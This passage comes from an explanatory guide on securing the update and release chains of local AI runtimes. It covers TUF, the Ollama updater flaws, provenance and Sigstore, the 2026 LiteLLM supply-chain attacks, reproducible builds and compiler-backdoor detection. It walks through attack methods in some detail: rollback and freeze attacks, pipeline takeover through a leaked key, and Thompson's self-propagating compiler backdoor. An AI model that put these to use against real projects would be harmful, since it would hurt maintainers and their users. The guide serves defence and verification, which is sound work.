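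The snapshot key is on the same server, so an intruder there would probably get both keys. With both, they can keep updates from the machine for up to three months, until the lists expire. They can also sign a snapshot 59 that combines program list 42 with library list 12. Neither list number is lower than the one the client last received, so the client accepts the snapshot and installs the new program with the old library. That could crash the program or leave a flaw in the library unfixed, although the project published both files.

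Attackers with stolen signing keys could also do lasting damage with a fast-forward attack, in which they sign metadata with a very high version number. Clients would then reject every later genuine file because its number was lower. To recover, Heron's root key holders replace the stolen keys, which prompts clients to discard their stored timestamp and snapshot versions.

If the attacker also steals one targets key from a developer's laptop, they gain nothing more, because a list needs two signatures. Only with a second targets key can they sign a list containing a malicious program and then get clients to accept it using the two server keys. The two targets keys wouldn't be enough without the server keys, since a forged list wouldn't match the hash in the snapshot. (TUF makes that hash optional, and without it the attacker might be able to substitute a forged list with the same version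 number.)

The project can still recover if three root key holders sign a new root file that lists new targets keys. Clients that receive this file stop accepting the stolen keys, but machines that have already installed the malicious program need separate treatment. An attacker who gets three root keys can replace every other key, and users then need a new root file from some other source.

Uptane, the version of TUF for cars, similarly uses roles so that losing one key need not affect the security of the whole system. Heron's project could lose its entire server and one developer's laptop to an attacker in the same week, and the attacker still couldn't install their own program.

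### What Ollama's repaired check leaves open

The repaired Windows updater checks the file's publisher, its integrity and where it is written. Hartmann's account of the fix does not mention comparing version numbers to confirm that a release is current, so an attacker who controls the update response could in principle offer an older release, 0.23.2. If that installer has a valid signature from Ollama Inc., it would pass the new check, and installing it would bring back both updater flaws. Installing 0.17.0, which is older still, would also bring back a flaw that let outsiders read the runtime's memory.

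An early version of Ollama's Windows updater, in *updater_windows.go*, did not check versions itself. It ran the first installer it found in the staging folder, with the installer's prompts suppressed. The installer might still refuse to replace a newer version with an older one, and Ollama has since rewritten the updater code, so rollback is a possibility to test for rather than an established flaw.

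Hartmann's account doesn't mention signed expiry dates either. Without them, a client has no way to distinguish a period with no new releases from an attack that withholds updates. Ollama users experienced something similar by accident. According to the release notes that Iron Bank reproduces, people on 0.17.1 would not receive 0.17.4 automatically and had to download Ollama again. Version 0.17.1 had fixed the memory flaw, so careful users were especially likely to have it. Anyone who didn't read the notes could have stayed on that version for months, with both updater flaws, believing they were up to date.

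A stolen signing key would defeat the repaired check, because the check requires only one signature. Ollama's release instructions for version 0.9.0 show that the build service stored the Apple signing credentials for macOS and passed them to the build script. An intruder who could change that script could probably have signed their own program. The arrangements for Windows may be different, as may the current ones. A certificate authority can revoke a stolen certificate, but whether Windows then rejects the file depends on how the updater calls the verification function.

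The check also depends on every certificate authority that Windows accepts. If one of them mistakenly issued a signing certificate in the name of Ollama Inc. to someone else, that person's installers would pass. The Update Framework (TUF) avoids this because the client accepts only the keys in its own root file, and TUF's early specification rules out deriving any authority from outside keys.

Mix-and-match hardly applies to Ollama's own files. The installer bundles the runtime with its GPU libraries, so one signature covers the whole set.

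### Whether a small project can afford it

Full TUF is a lot of work for a project with two or three maintainers. They need several people to hold keys, a signing procedure, and a server that signs a new timestamp every day. If that server fails over a holiday weekend, every user's update client reports an error. If the maintainers lose too many root keys, they can no longer replace any key, and users have to reinstall by hand.

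Frequent releases make offline signing harder. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists five versions of Ollama, 0.40.13 to 0.40.17, between 29 October and 21 November 2026. With Heron's settings, two people would have had to take out their offline keys five times in just over three weeks. A team doing this will be tempted to put the keys on the build server, which would remove the protection the threshold provides.

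Such a project can use a smaller version of TUF. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, written for Morphir, an open-source project in the financial industry, requires at least two root signatures but only one targets signature. It doesn't use delegation for any purpose of its own. It keeps strict size limits, such as 64 KiB for a timestamp file and 1 MiB for a snapshot. Maintainers can use existing Go and Rust libraries for the client's checks instead of writing their own.

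The drawback is that a thief needs only one targets key, along with the server keys, to publish a malicious release. If the targets key is also on the build server, a single break-in could be enough. But the root keys are still offline, so the project can revoke the stolen keys and recover without asking every user to reinstall. That is considerably better than having one signing key with no planned way to replace it.

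At a minimum, a project can publish a short signed file with each release, containing the version number, the installer's hash and an expiry date. The client checks the signature with a key it already has, refuses any version lower than the installed one, and warns the user when the date has passed. This stops simple rollback attacks and exposes freeze attacks, but it doesn't help if someone steals the signing key.

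The argument about effort also has little bearing on what went wrong at Ollama. The Mac version already checked signatures, and the Windows fix mainly calls a function built into Windows, so the project could have made it in January. It seems reasonable to expect any self-updating runtime to check signatures and versions, and to expect separate roles from those with enough users to be worth a serious attacker's time.

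### Judging a runtime's updater

The following procedure takes an afternoon for an open-source runtime. It should start on a spare machine or a virtual one.

1. Find out which program does the updating, how often it checks, and how to turn it off. Some projects also offer a version with no updater. When a user on GitHub asked Ollama for an off switch, before the app had one, the reply pointed to a stand-alone Mac program without the update code.
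2. Find the verification function for the operating system in use, and read it to the end. It should be able to fail, and the updater should delete the file and stop when it does. A check on macOS is no evidence about Windows.
3. See what the function compares the file with. A hash from the same server as the file adds little. The client should use a public key that came with the program, or a signature from a publisher whose exact name it checks.
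4. Look for a rule that refuses older versions, and for a signed expiry date. If there is neither, compare the installed version with the project's release page once a month, preferably from another network.
5. Check where file and folder names come from. If the server supplies any part of them, the client should clean that part and confirm that the finished path is inside the staging folder.
6. Test it. If the runtime has a setting for the update address, point it at a test server and offer a harmless program with no signature, then a genuine but older release. The client should refuse both.
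7. Search for earlier security reports and see how long the project took to answer them. Compare the affected versions in the databases with what the finders wrote.

If the updater fails step 2, 3 or 5, or if the code is closed and it accepts the unsigned program in step 6, it is safer to turn off automatic downloads and install each release by hand after checking its signature with the operating system's own tools, such as `Get-AuthenticodeSignature` on Windows or `codesign --verify` on a Mac. The signer's name also needs checking, because a valid signature from an unknown company proves very little. If the updater fails only on older versions or expiry dates, automatic updates are probably still worth having, because an attacker would need to control the update response and could deliver only software that the vendor once released.

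## Checking who built a release and from what source

Ollama's repaired Windows updater can confirm that Ollama Inc. signed an installer, but not which source code went into it. Most projects build their releases with a pipeline, a series of automated scripts that fetch the source code, compile it, sign the result and upload it. The signing script signs whatever file the earlier steps produced, even if an intruder has altered it.

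LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October, the project's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM is a gateway, not a runtime, but like many runtimes it is distributed as a Python package and a container image. Seven months earlier, attackers had published two malicious versions without using the pipeline. To catch both attacks, a user needed to know who had built each file and from what source.

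### What a provenance statement contains

Provenance statements (signed build records) usually follow a format from in-toto, an open-source project for securing how software is produced. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists files by name and hash, and a predicate, which contains claims about them. For builds, the predicate normally follows the SLSA framework.

Suppose Heron, the invented runtime from the previous section, publishes version 4.2 for Linux. In simplified form, its statement might look like this.

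| Field | Heron's value | What the user compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `heron-4.2-linux.tar.gz`, SHA-256 starting 9c41e0 | The hash of the downloaded file |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted build service | The service the project says it uses |
| Build process | `release.yml` in heron-project/heron | The project's documented release script |
| Source | heron-project/heron, tag v4.2 | The project's real address, letter by letter |
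| Inputs | Commit 5b1f7a, plus anything else the builder recorded | The commit behind the public tag |
| Run | Number and time of the build | The project's public build history |

A commit is a saved state of the source code, identified by its own hash. A tag is a readable label, such as v4.2, that the project attaches to a commit.

To check the statement, the user's program hashes the download and looks for that hash in the statement's subject. It then verifies the signature, checks that the signer is the expected one, and compares the builder, source and inputs with values the user chose in advance. The checks after signature verification are needed because a valid signature alone shows only that somebody signed a statement about this file.

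The signer's identity is easy to confuse with the recorded source. The signer is whoever vouches for the statement, in this case GitHub's build service running Heron's release script. The source is the repository that supplied the code. Heron keeps its release script and code in the same repository, but a project can keep them in separate repositories, as LiteLLM does. A genuine release script can then fetch the wrong code.

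SLSA grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance statements. At level 1 the project provides a statement, but it may be unsigned, so it mainly helps to catch mistakes. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the statement, so any later edit invalidates the signature. At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the project's build scripts, so a malicious script can't forge the statement.

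SLSA's build levels don rate the build process, not the code itself. If the source is malicious, the provenance for a level 3 build still accurately describes how the service built it. Even at level 3, SLSA doesn't require the provenance to list every input, so it may not record code that a script downloads from a second repository during the build.

### Signing without a stored key

A project that signs every release with the same key has to store that key between releases, and an attacker could copy it. Sigstore, a free public signing service, uses a new key for each signature. Heron's pipeline would use it as follows.

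1. The build job asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short message, with GitHub's signature, that identifies the repository, script and tag the job is running from.
2. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
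4. The program signs the provenance statement and discards the secret key.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, which returns a proof that the log contains the new entry.
6. The project publishes the statement, signature, certificate and proof with the release.

Users nearly always check a release after the certificate has expired. The signature stays valid because a timestamp, from the log or a separate service, shows that it existed during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. The user's program also needs Sigstore's own public keys, which Sigstore distributes through TUF.

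The user has to state which identity to expect, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a Fulcio certificate for their own repository, so an attacker's file can carry a valid Sigstore signature. There is no stored signing key to steal, but anyone who can start Heron's release script can get a certificate in Heron's name.

### How a log proves that it contains an entry

Having every user download the whole log would be impractical, so the log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs and keeps combining the results until a single value remains, called the root. It signs and publishes the root.

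For example, a toy log might have four entries with the hashes 11, 24, 36 and 42. To combine two hashes, we multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 5, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by 97.

- Entries 1 and 2: 3 × 11 + 5 × 24 = 153, remainder 56
- Entries 3 and 4: 3 × 36 + 5 × 42 = 318, remainder 27
- Root: 3 × 56 + 5 × 27 = 303, remainder 12

Heron's signature is the third entry. The user's program hashes it and gets 36. The log supplies the neighbour's hash (42) and the combined value of the other pair (56). The program combines 36 and 42 to get 27, then combines 56 and 27 to get 12, which matches the signed root. If the third entry were different and had the hash 37, the same steps would give a final value of 27 instead of 12.

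Someone could easily find false values that also lead to 12 in this toy version, but nobody knows how to do that with SHA-256. The proof stays short because each doubling of the log adds only one hash. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

The same arithmetic shows that nobody has removed old entries. When a fifth entry with the hash 50 arrives, 3 × 12 + 5 × 50 = 286, which leaves a remainder of 92 as the new root. Anyone who saved the old root, 12, needs only the 50 to confirm that the new root still covers the first four entries.

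A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to Heron's developers and the other to a victim. Independent witnesses can expose this by comparing the signed roots that different people receive. The log accepts any properly signed entry, including one for a malicious release, so Heron's developers have to monitor it.

### Uploading to PyPI without a long-lived secret

Many users install Python runtimes such as vLLM from PyPI. A project can upload releases there with an API token, a secret that works like a password and may stay valid for years. Trusted publishing avoids storing such a token. The project registers once with PyPI which repository and script may publish its releases. At release time, the script sends PyPI a GitHub identity token like the one Sigstore accepts. PyPI checks it against the registration and returns an upload token that expires within minutes.

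Trusted publishing controls who can upload, but by itself it gives users nothing to check. The script can attach a signed statement to each file for users to check, and PyPI rejects the statement if its signer isn't the registered publisher. The simplest statement records only that a particular script published a particular file. The script can also attach full SLSA provenance, which includes details of the source.

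These statements protect only users who check them. When PyPI introduced them in November 2024, its standard installer, pip, did not check them, so it would have installed a file without warning even if the file's statement listed the wrong repository. Unless an installer is documented to do this check, it is safer to assume that the owner has to run it separately, for example with the `pypi-attestations` program.

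### March 2026: uploads from outside the pipeline

The first LiteLLM attack started with Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that scans software for known flaws and that many projects run in their pipelines. On 19 March, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP used the service account aqua-bot to publish a malicious Trivy release, 0.69.4. The group also took over 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers made these tags point to the malicious release. A project that requested an old version by its tag would therefore have received the new code, unlike one that requested a particular commit hash.

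LiteLLM's pipeline used the Trivy scanner without fixing a version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, gives two further causes: all the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for PyPI and the container registries. As Dholakia and Jaff understand it, the malicious scanner ran there and let the attackers obtain the credentials.

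On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, then uploaded 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They appear to have bypassed the official release process, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* cites Endor Labs researchers who found that the malicious code was not in the project's GitHub repository. *The LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (asadani, 2026) reports that neither version had a matching tag or GitHub release.

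| Check on 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Passes | PyPI calculated its listed hash from the malicious file |
| Signature | Unavailable | PyPI accepts signed statements only from trusted publishers, and LiteLLM still used a stored credential |
| Signer's identity | Unavailable | There was no signature |
| Recorded source | Unavailable | There was no provenance statement |
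| Matching public tag | Fails | GitHub had no tag for either version |

Three of the five checks were unavailable, but that wouldn't have alarmed anyone, because earlier LiteLLM packages lacked the same information. The tag was the only useful clue, and checking for it takes about a minute. An owner whose installer accepted only previously recorded hashes would also have been safe until they approved the new version. LiteLLM's official container image was similarly protected because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies.

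None of these checks revealed the attack. Version 1.82.8 included a file that runs whenever Python starts. Snyk reports that the malware also started Python, which ran the file again, and the copies multiplied until one user's computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. The next day, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026) relayed the warning to the oss-security mailing list. Less noticeable malware might have stayed on PyPI for longer than the roughly 40 minutes these versions were available.

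LiteLLM then ran a stronger version of the tag check on its older releases. Its staff downloaded the published versions from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, recorded their SHA-256 hashes, searched them for traces of the malware and compared their contents with the corresponding commits. They reported that every version matched.

### What LiteLLM hardened

Less than a week after the attack, Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* described a new pipeline. Security scans now ran in an isolated environment, and a separate repository handled releases. Trusted publishing replaced the stored PyPI credential. Nobody could move a Docker release tag after publication. The pipeline signed every container image with Cosign, Sigstore's tool for containers, but used a single stored key instead of the short-lived certificates described above. SLSA provenance was planned but not yet in place.

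According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), LiteLLM also safeguarded its releases by requiring an authorised engineer to start each one and a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve it.

These changes protected well against attacks like the one in March, because a compromised scanner would no longer have found a PyPI credential to steal. They protected much less against someone who could change the release pipeline itself.

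### October 2026: a malicious release from the real pipeline

LiteLLM suggested in early updates that the October attacker had found GitHub tokens in an internal server's logs. It corrected this in its final root-cause report of 23 October, and The Hacker News describes the sequence of events established in that report.

On 27 May, a configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository exposed the master key to the company's Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then used short-lived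 branches to run scripts that captured two engineers' tokens.

On 21 October, the attacker overrode branch protection, the setting that stops people from changing important code without approval. They altered the release pipeline to fetch its source from Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. They used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the container images followed seven minutes later. The attacker then deleted the records of the run.

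TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that the attacker left the application's code unchanged but added to the package three files that Python processed at startup. The official GitHub tag for 1.107.0 didn't contain the malware, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, so reviewing the tagged source before updating wouldn't have revealed it.

| Check on 1.107.0 | Python package | Container image |
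|---|---|---|
| Hash | Passes | Passes |
| Signature | Not established | Passes, because the pipeline signed the image with LiteLLM's key |
| Signer's identity | Not established; a PyPI statement from the real pipeline would pass | Passes, because the key was LiteLLM's own |
| Recorded source | Not established | Fails, because the build records contain Berri-AI/litellm |
| Matching public tag | Passes if the user only looks for a tag; fails if they compare the contents | The same |

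The entry for the image's source comes from Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. Those build records don't show what PyPI's provenance for the Python package contained, or whether the package had any, and the two records could well differ. PyPI's simplest statement identifies the script that uploaded the file, and that script ran in LiteLLM's genuine release repository. The statement could therefore have been valid and accurate without mentioning Berri-AI. If the pipeline did sign a statement through Sigstore, the log should still have an entry for it, although PyPI has withdrawn the package.

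The image's recorded source was a good clue, but a person could easily overlook one hyphen, so a program should compare the name with a stored value. The clue also depended partly on the attacker's carelessness, because someone who controls a release script may be able to write the correct repository name into any record that the script itself produces.

Comparing the contents with the official tag was more reliable, because it would have revealed the three extra files regardless of what the records contained. This works well for Python code, which people can read. For a compiled runtime, the owner would need a reproducible build to make the same comparison.

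The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites the security company Wiz, which counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package. Such counts can include downloads by mirrors and automated scanners, so the number of infected machines is probably lower. Security companies that inspect new packages noticed the release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid.

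### Why the hardening failed, and what LiteLLM changed next

LiteLLM's team says it had relaxed the approval rule earlier that week so it could publish more often and bring fixes to older versions. The new rule let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and could satisfy the rule alone.

The office device rule might have stopped the release, because stolen tokens alone wouldn't have satisfied it. But the attacker also had an owner's access and had already overridden branch protection, so they might have removed the device rule too. The unrevoked master key and the unrestricted owner's token were more basic failures. Trusted publishing worked as intended by letting only the registered pipeline upload, but it couldn't help once the attacker controlled that pipeline.

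LiteLLM replaced its image signing key on 23 October and, according to The Vanguard USA, began revoking every token for its internal systems and its suppliers' platforms. From version 1.111.0-dev.3, in mid-November, it signed images using Cosign with short-lived certificates, so there was no stored key for a thief to copy and use elsewhere. The new method wouldn't have exposed the October release, because the certificate would have identified LiteLLM's real release script. The certificate can also record which commit of the script ran, but IT-Administrator describes LiteLLM's release repository as private, so outsiders can't inspect the changes.

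The two changes to signing came less than four weeks apart, and each one breaks checks set up for the old arrangement. An owner who sees a check fail after a legitimate change may be tempted to switch it off. LiteLLM published the replacement key's fingerprint, a short hash of the key, in its incident post so that users could confirm the key, but not until a week after the change.

LiteLLM also reviewed the release schedule that had led it to relax the rule. On 2 November, it announced changes to how often it publishes releases and a trial of a long-term support version (LiteLLM, 2026).

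LiteLLM's new private registry also makes source checks harder for some customers. The registry will receive fixes for the most severe flaws before the public does, because AI agents can quickly turn a published fix into an attack (LiteLLM, 2026). The reasoning is sensible, and customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release had escaped the October attack. But until LiteLLM publishes the corresponding source, customers using the registry have no public tag to compare a fix with.

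### A verification policy for one runtime

After the March attack, Mozilla.ai published *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. According to a summary by the AI company Arthur, it recommends fixing exact versions with their hashes, inspecting Python's startup files, using trusted publishing, and comparing packages with their source before deploying them. The policy below applies similar advice to Heron 4.2 on an office server. For a real runtime, the owner would take the names from the project's documentation and check them against several earlier releases.

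1. **Download.** Turn off automatic updates. Download `heron-4.2-linux.tar.gz` to a separate machine and don't run or install it there.
2. **Signer and source.** Run the command below. It looks for a statement that matches the file's hash, verifies the signature, and requires the expected repository, release script and tag.

```
gh attestation verify heron-4.2-linux.tar.gz \
  --repo heron-project/heron \
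  --signer-workflow heron-project/heron/.github/workflows/release.yml \
  --source-ref refs/tags/v4.2
```

3. **Inputs.** The command checks the repository whose script ran, so code that the script fetched from elsewhere could escape it. Print the full statement by adding `--format json`, and reject the release if the inputs include an unfamiliar repository. Use a program to compare the names with a saved list.
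4. **Public tag.** Confirm that v4.2 exists on the project's public page and points to the commit in the statement. Read the changes since the installed version, starting with the release scripts, install scripts and dependencies.
5. **Contents.** Unpack the file without running anything in it. Compare its readable files with the tagged source and find an explanation for every extra one. Treat compiled files as unchecked unless someone independent has reproduced them.
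6. **Hash.** Record the SHA-256 hash of the approved file. Other machines may install only a file with that hash, even if another download has the same version number.
7. **Failures.** Treat a missing statement as a failed check if earlier releases had one. Keep the installed version, save the rejected file and ask the developers about it through a channel that doesn't depend on their GitHub account.
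8. **Changes of signer.** If Heron moves its release script or changes how it signs, wait until the project has confirmed the new details in two separate places. Then update the saved values and repeat the checks from step 2.
9. **Urgent fixes.** The owner may postpone the comparison in step 5 for an urgent security fix, but must write down why and finish it within two days. Steps 2 to 4 take only a few minutes and still apply.

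If a runtime's publisher provides no provenance, the owner cannot do steps 2 and 3. The owner can still check the publisher's signature where there is one, look for the public tag and compare the readable files. These checks give no evidence that a compiled program was built from the tagged source, so the owner should either build the runtime from that source or limit what the downloaded program can access.

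## Checking releases when the vendor may be hostile or under orders

The policy for Heron rejects files that didn't come from Heron's own pipeline and source. But it would accept a harmful release that Heron's developers made on purpose, because they control the code, the release script and the identity that signs the result. A company with closed source and a private build server can also write whatever it likes in its provenance statements.

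A vendor may also act against its will. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write and sign a version of its iPhone software that would run on only one phone, so that the FBI could try passcodes without the phone erasing itself. Apple refused, and the government dropped the request the next month after finding another way to unlock the phone. If Apple had complied, the phone would have accepted the software as genuine, and no other customer would have received a copy.

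Outsiders can check a release by rebuilding it from its public source, testing the compiler they used, and making sure every customer receives the same file. How much they can check depends on what the vendor has published, and graphics card vendors have published little.

### Rebuilding a runtime from its source

If outsiders can reproduce a vendor's compiled file exactly from the public source, the vendor's build server can't have added anything of its own. A backdoor would then have to be in the source, where someone may find it, or in tools that both sides used.

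llama.cpp is a good runtime to try this on, because its source and release scripts are public and its simplest Linux version contains no GPU code.

1. Download the processor-only release for Linux, record its SHA-256 hash and unpack it without running it.
2. Fetch the source at the same tag, with its full history. The build script counts the commits to get a build number, so an incomplete history gives a different program.
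3. Read the project's release script and note the operating system, the compiler version and every build option.
4. Set up a clean container with those versions, and put the source in the same folder that the script used.
5. Build it with a fixed date and without tuning for the local processor. The commands below need the release script's other options added to them.

```
export SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=$(git log -1 --format=%ct)
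cmake -B build -DCMAKE_BUILD_TYPE=Release -DGGML_NATIVE=OFF
cmake --build build
sha256sum build/bin/*
```

6. Repeat the build in a second clean container. If the two results differ from each other, a difference from the vendor's file means very little.
7. Compare each file with the vendor's. Diffoscope, a free tool, unpacks two files and prints where they differ.
8. Find an explanation for every difference, then publish the result so that other users of the same file can rely on it.

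The first build will probably not match the vendor's. GitHub regularly updates the machines that run builds, so the compiler from last month's release may no longer be the default. llama.cpp writes the compiler's version into the program, so even a minor compiler update changes the hash. Other projects embed the build time or a folder name. `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, a convention from the Reproducible Builds project, gives build tools a fixed date to use instead of the current time. On Windows and macOS, the vendor's signature is often inside the program file, so the user has to remove it before comparing.

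A mismatch between the vendor's file and a rebuild from source is weak evidence of an attack. If the two files differ only in a date and a folder name, the rebuild still shows that the rest of the vendor's file matches what the source code produces. A few hundred unexplained bytes of machine code, however, are a good reason to ask the developers about the difference.

GPU versions are much harder to reproduce. To build llama.cpp for an Nvidia card, the user needs Nvidia's CUDA compiler, which anyone can download but whose full source only Nvidia has. The compiler's temporary file names can include a process number that changes with each run, and traces of these names can end up in the output. CUDA programs can also contain intermediate code, which the driver translates into the card's own instructions on the user's machine. Two people can build identical intermediate code and still not know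 which instructions the card receives.

The finished runtime also relies on closed libraries such as cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix routines. An outsider can confirm that the copy in a release matches the one Nvidia offers for download. A match shows that the runtime's developers didn't change the library, but it doesn't show what Nvidia put in it.

An owner who only wants to avoid the vendor's build server can install their own build without comparing it to the vendor's release, but that protects only one machine or office. Publishing a match between the two builds also helps people who will never compile anything.

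### When the compiler adds the backdoor

Matching files are reassuring only if the compiler does what its own source code describes. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* showed how an attacker could hide a backdoor in a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code.

The attacker first changes the compiler so that it recognises the operating system's login program and adds a secret password while compiling it. The source of the login program stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can find the change. The attacker therefore adds a second rule that makes the compiler insert both rules whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker builds this compiler once, installs it and restores the original source. Every later compiler built with it has the backdoor, even though reviewers find nothing wrong in the source of the compiler or the login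 program.

If a compiler like this recognised llama.cpp, a hundred volunteers could rebuild the runtime with it and all get the same infected file, with a hash that matched the vendor's.

David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, explains in full his method for detecting such a compiler. The method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from unrelated developers.

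Suppose the suspect compiler is called Finch and is written in the language it compiles. When a program doubles a number, Finch's source code has it produce an ADD instruction. The second compiler, Wren, produces a SHIFT instruction instead. Both instructions are correct, so programs compiled with Finch and Wren behave alike but contain different bytes.

1. Compile Finch's source with Finch. The output should be identical to the Finch program already installed. If it isn't, the tester has the wrong source or settings and has to sort that out first. An infected Finch passes this step, because it puts its backdoor back in.
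2. Compile Finch's source with Wren. The result, stage 1, is full of SHIFT instructions because Wren made it. But it follows Finch's source, so when it compiles something, it produces ADD.
3. Compile Finch's source with stage 1. The result, stage 2, contains ADD instructions, as the original Finch program does.
4. Compare stage 2 with the original Finch program, byte by byte.

If Finch is clean, the original and stage 2 are identical. If it is infected, the original contains backdoor code that isn't in Finch's source. Nothing would cause Wren to add that code, so stage 2 lacks it and the comparison fails.

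The method assumes that Wren does not contain the same attack, although it may have other faults that don't affect this job. Wren must also be able to compile Finch's source, which rules out many pairs of compilers. Finch must give the same output each time it compiles the same input. The operating system and the comparison program must not interfere, so a careful tester runs the Wren steps on a different kind of machine. A match shows only that the Finch program corresponds to its source, so the method would not detect a backdoor written openly in that source.

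Wheeler applied the method to four compilers. They included a Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate backdoor, which the test exposed, and GCC, the compiler that builds much of Linux, with Intel's compiler in Wren's role. In principle, someone can do the same for the compilers that build llama.cpp for ordinary processors. They can't do it for Nvidia's CUDA compiler without its full source. Few owners of a local AI system would ever run this test themselves, but one careful result for a common compiler version is useful to everyone who builds with it. (Compilers that convert models for a particular chip can also add backdoors, which call for tests of the model's outputs.)

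### Making sure everyone gets the same file

Rebuilding a release doesn't help a customer who received a different one. If Heron's developers sent a special build to a single law firm, volunteers rebuilding the ordinary release would still get a match and report no problem.

Customers could compare hashes with one another, but this works badly unless the target takes part. If 50 of Heron's 10,000 customers, chosen at random, publish the hashes they received, the chance that the target is among them is 0.5%.

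A transparency log gives better protection if the update client refuses every file that isn't in it. Heron would then have to put the special build in the public log before the law firm's machine would install it. Anyone reading the log would see two entries for Heron 4.2 on Linux, with different hashes, and could ask why. Outsiders have to watch the log because the developers themselves are under suspicion.

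The Go programming language has worked this way since 2019. Its checksum database is a transparency log of the hashes of public Go packages. By default, when a machine downloads a package version it hasn't used before, the `go` command compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. This keeps an author from quietly giving one developer a different version 1.4 from everybody else's. The Go team also made its compiler's releases reproducible and put them in the same log, so outsiders can confirm that everyone gets the same compiler and that it matches its source. Ollama is partly written in Go, so people who rebuild it get this protection for its Go dependencies, but people who download the finished installer don't.

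Google keeps a public log of the system images for its Pixel phones, starting with the Pixel 6. An owner can connect the phone to a computer, read a hash that covers the installed system software, and check that the log contains it. The owner has to do this manually, and it takes some technical skill.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone, has the strictest arrangement of the three. Its design would also suit an office AI server, though it is a cloud service. Apple records every production version of the server software in a public log and promises to publish the software within 90 days. Before an iPhone sends a request, it gets a signed attestation of what the server is running. It encrypts the request only for servers whose software is in the log. If Apple wanted to run special software for one customer, it would have to log that software first.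 The phone still relies on Apple for the server's hardware and the phone's own software.

A log can't show whether a release is harmful. A vendor can log a malicious build and send it to everyone, with a condition in the code that activates it only on one customer's machine. The log would then contain a single, ordinary-looking entry. Outsiders could find the condition only by examining the program, which is much easier if the source is public and the build is reproducible. A log that stores only hashes is less useful than one that keeps the files, because monitors may see an odd entry and have nothing to examine.

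A log can even mislead a careless reviewer. In early 2025, the security company Socket reported a malicious Go package whose name imitated that of BoltDB, a popular database. Its author had let Go's servers store the malicious version and then changed the tag on GitHub to point to clean code. The log worked as intended, since everyone kept getting the same file, but that file was malicious, and a developer who read the source on GitHub saw only the clean code.

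None of the main local runtimes appears to have an update client that requires a log entry for each release. Projects that sign with Sigstore, as LiteLLM now does for its images, leave entries in its log, and outsiders can watch for unexpected ones. GPU vendors appear to offer even less. Nvidia publishes reference values for the firmware of some data-centre cards, but it keeps them in its own list rather than in a public log, where others could detect a removed entry.

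### What outsiders can rebuild or inspect

| Part | What an outsider can do today | What rests on the vendor's word |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp, processor-only version | Read it, build it and try to match the published file | Little, once the files match |
| Ollama | Read and build the runtime | The published installer and the GPU libraries inside it |
| LM Studio | Watch the app's files and network traffic | The app's code |
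| Nvidia's CUDA compiler and libraries | Compare copies and test results | Most of their contents |
| AMD's ROCm compiler and libraries | Read and build most of them | The firmware on the card |
| Nvidia's kernel driver, open version | Read it and build it | The GSP firmware that it loads |
| GPU firmware | Compare hashes between machines | What the code does |
| System firmware | On a few boards, install an open replacement, usually with some closed parts | On most boards, nearly everything |
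| Chip | Very little without destroying it | The design and the manufacturing |
| Model weights | Compare hashes and sometimes repeat a conversion | The training |

AMD's position in the table is better than Nvidia's for libraries and about the same for firmware.

Skilled researchers can reverse-engineer closed firmware even when it is labelled "vendor's word", as Gu and colleagues partly did for the H100. But this takes months, and the next release can replace the code they studied.

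### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip that Chinese companies wanted to buy. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, reports that the regulator was concerned that someone could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export limits, but the US government blocked its sale to China in April and lifted the block only in mid-July.

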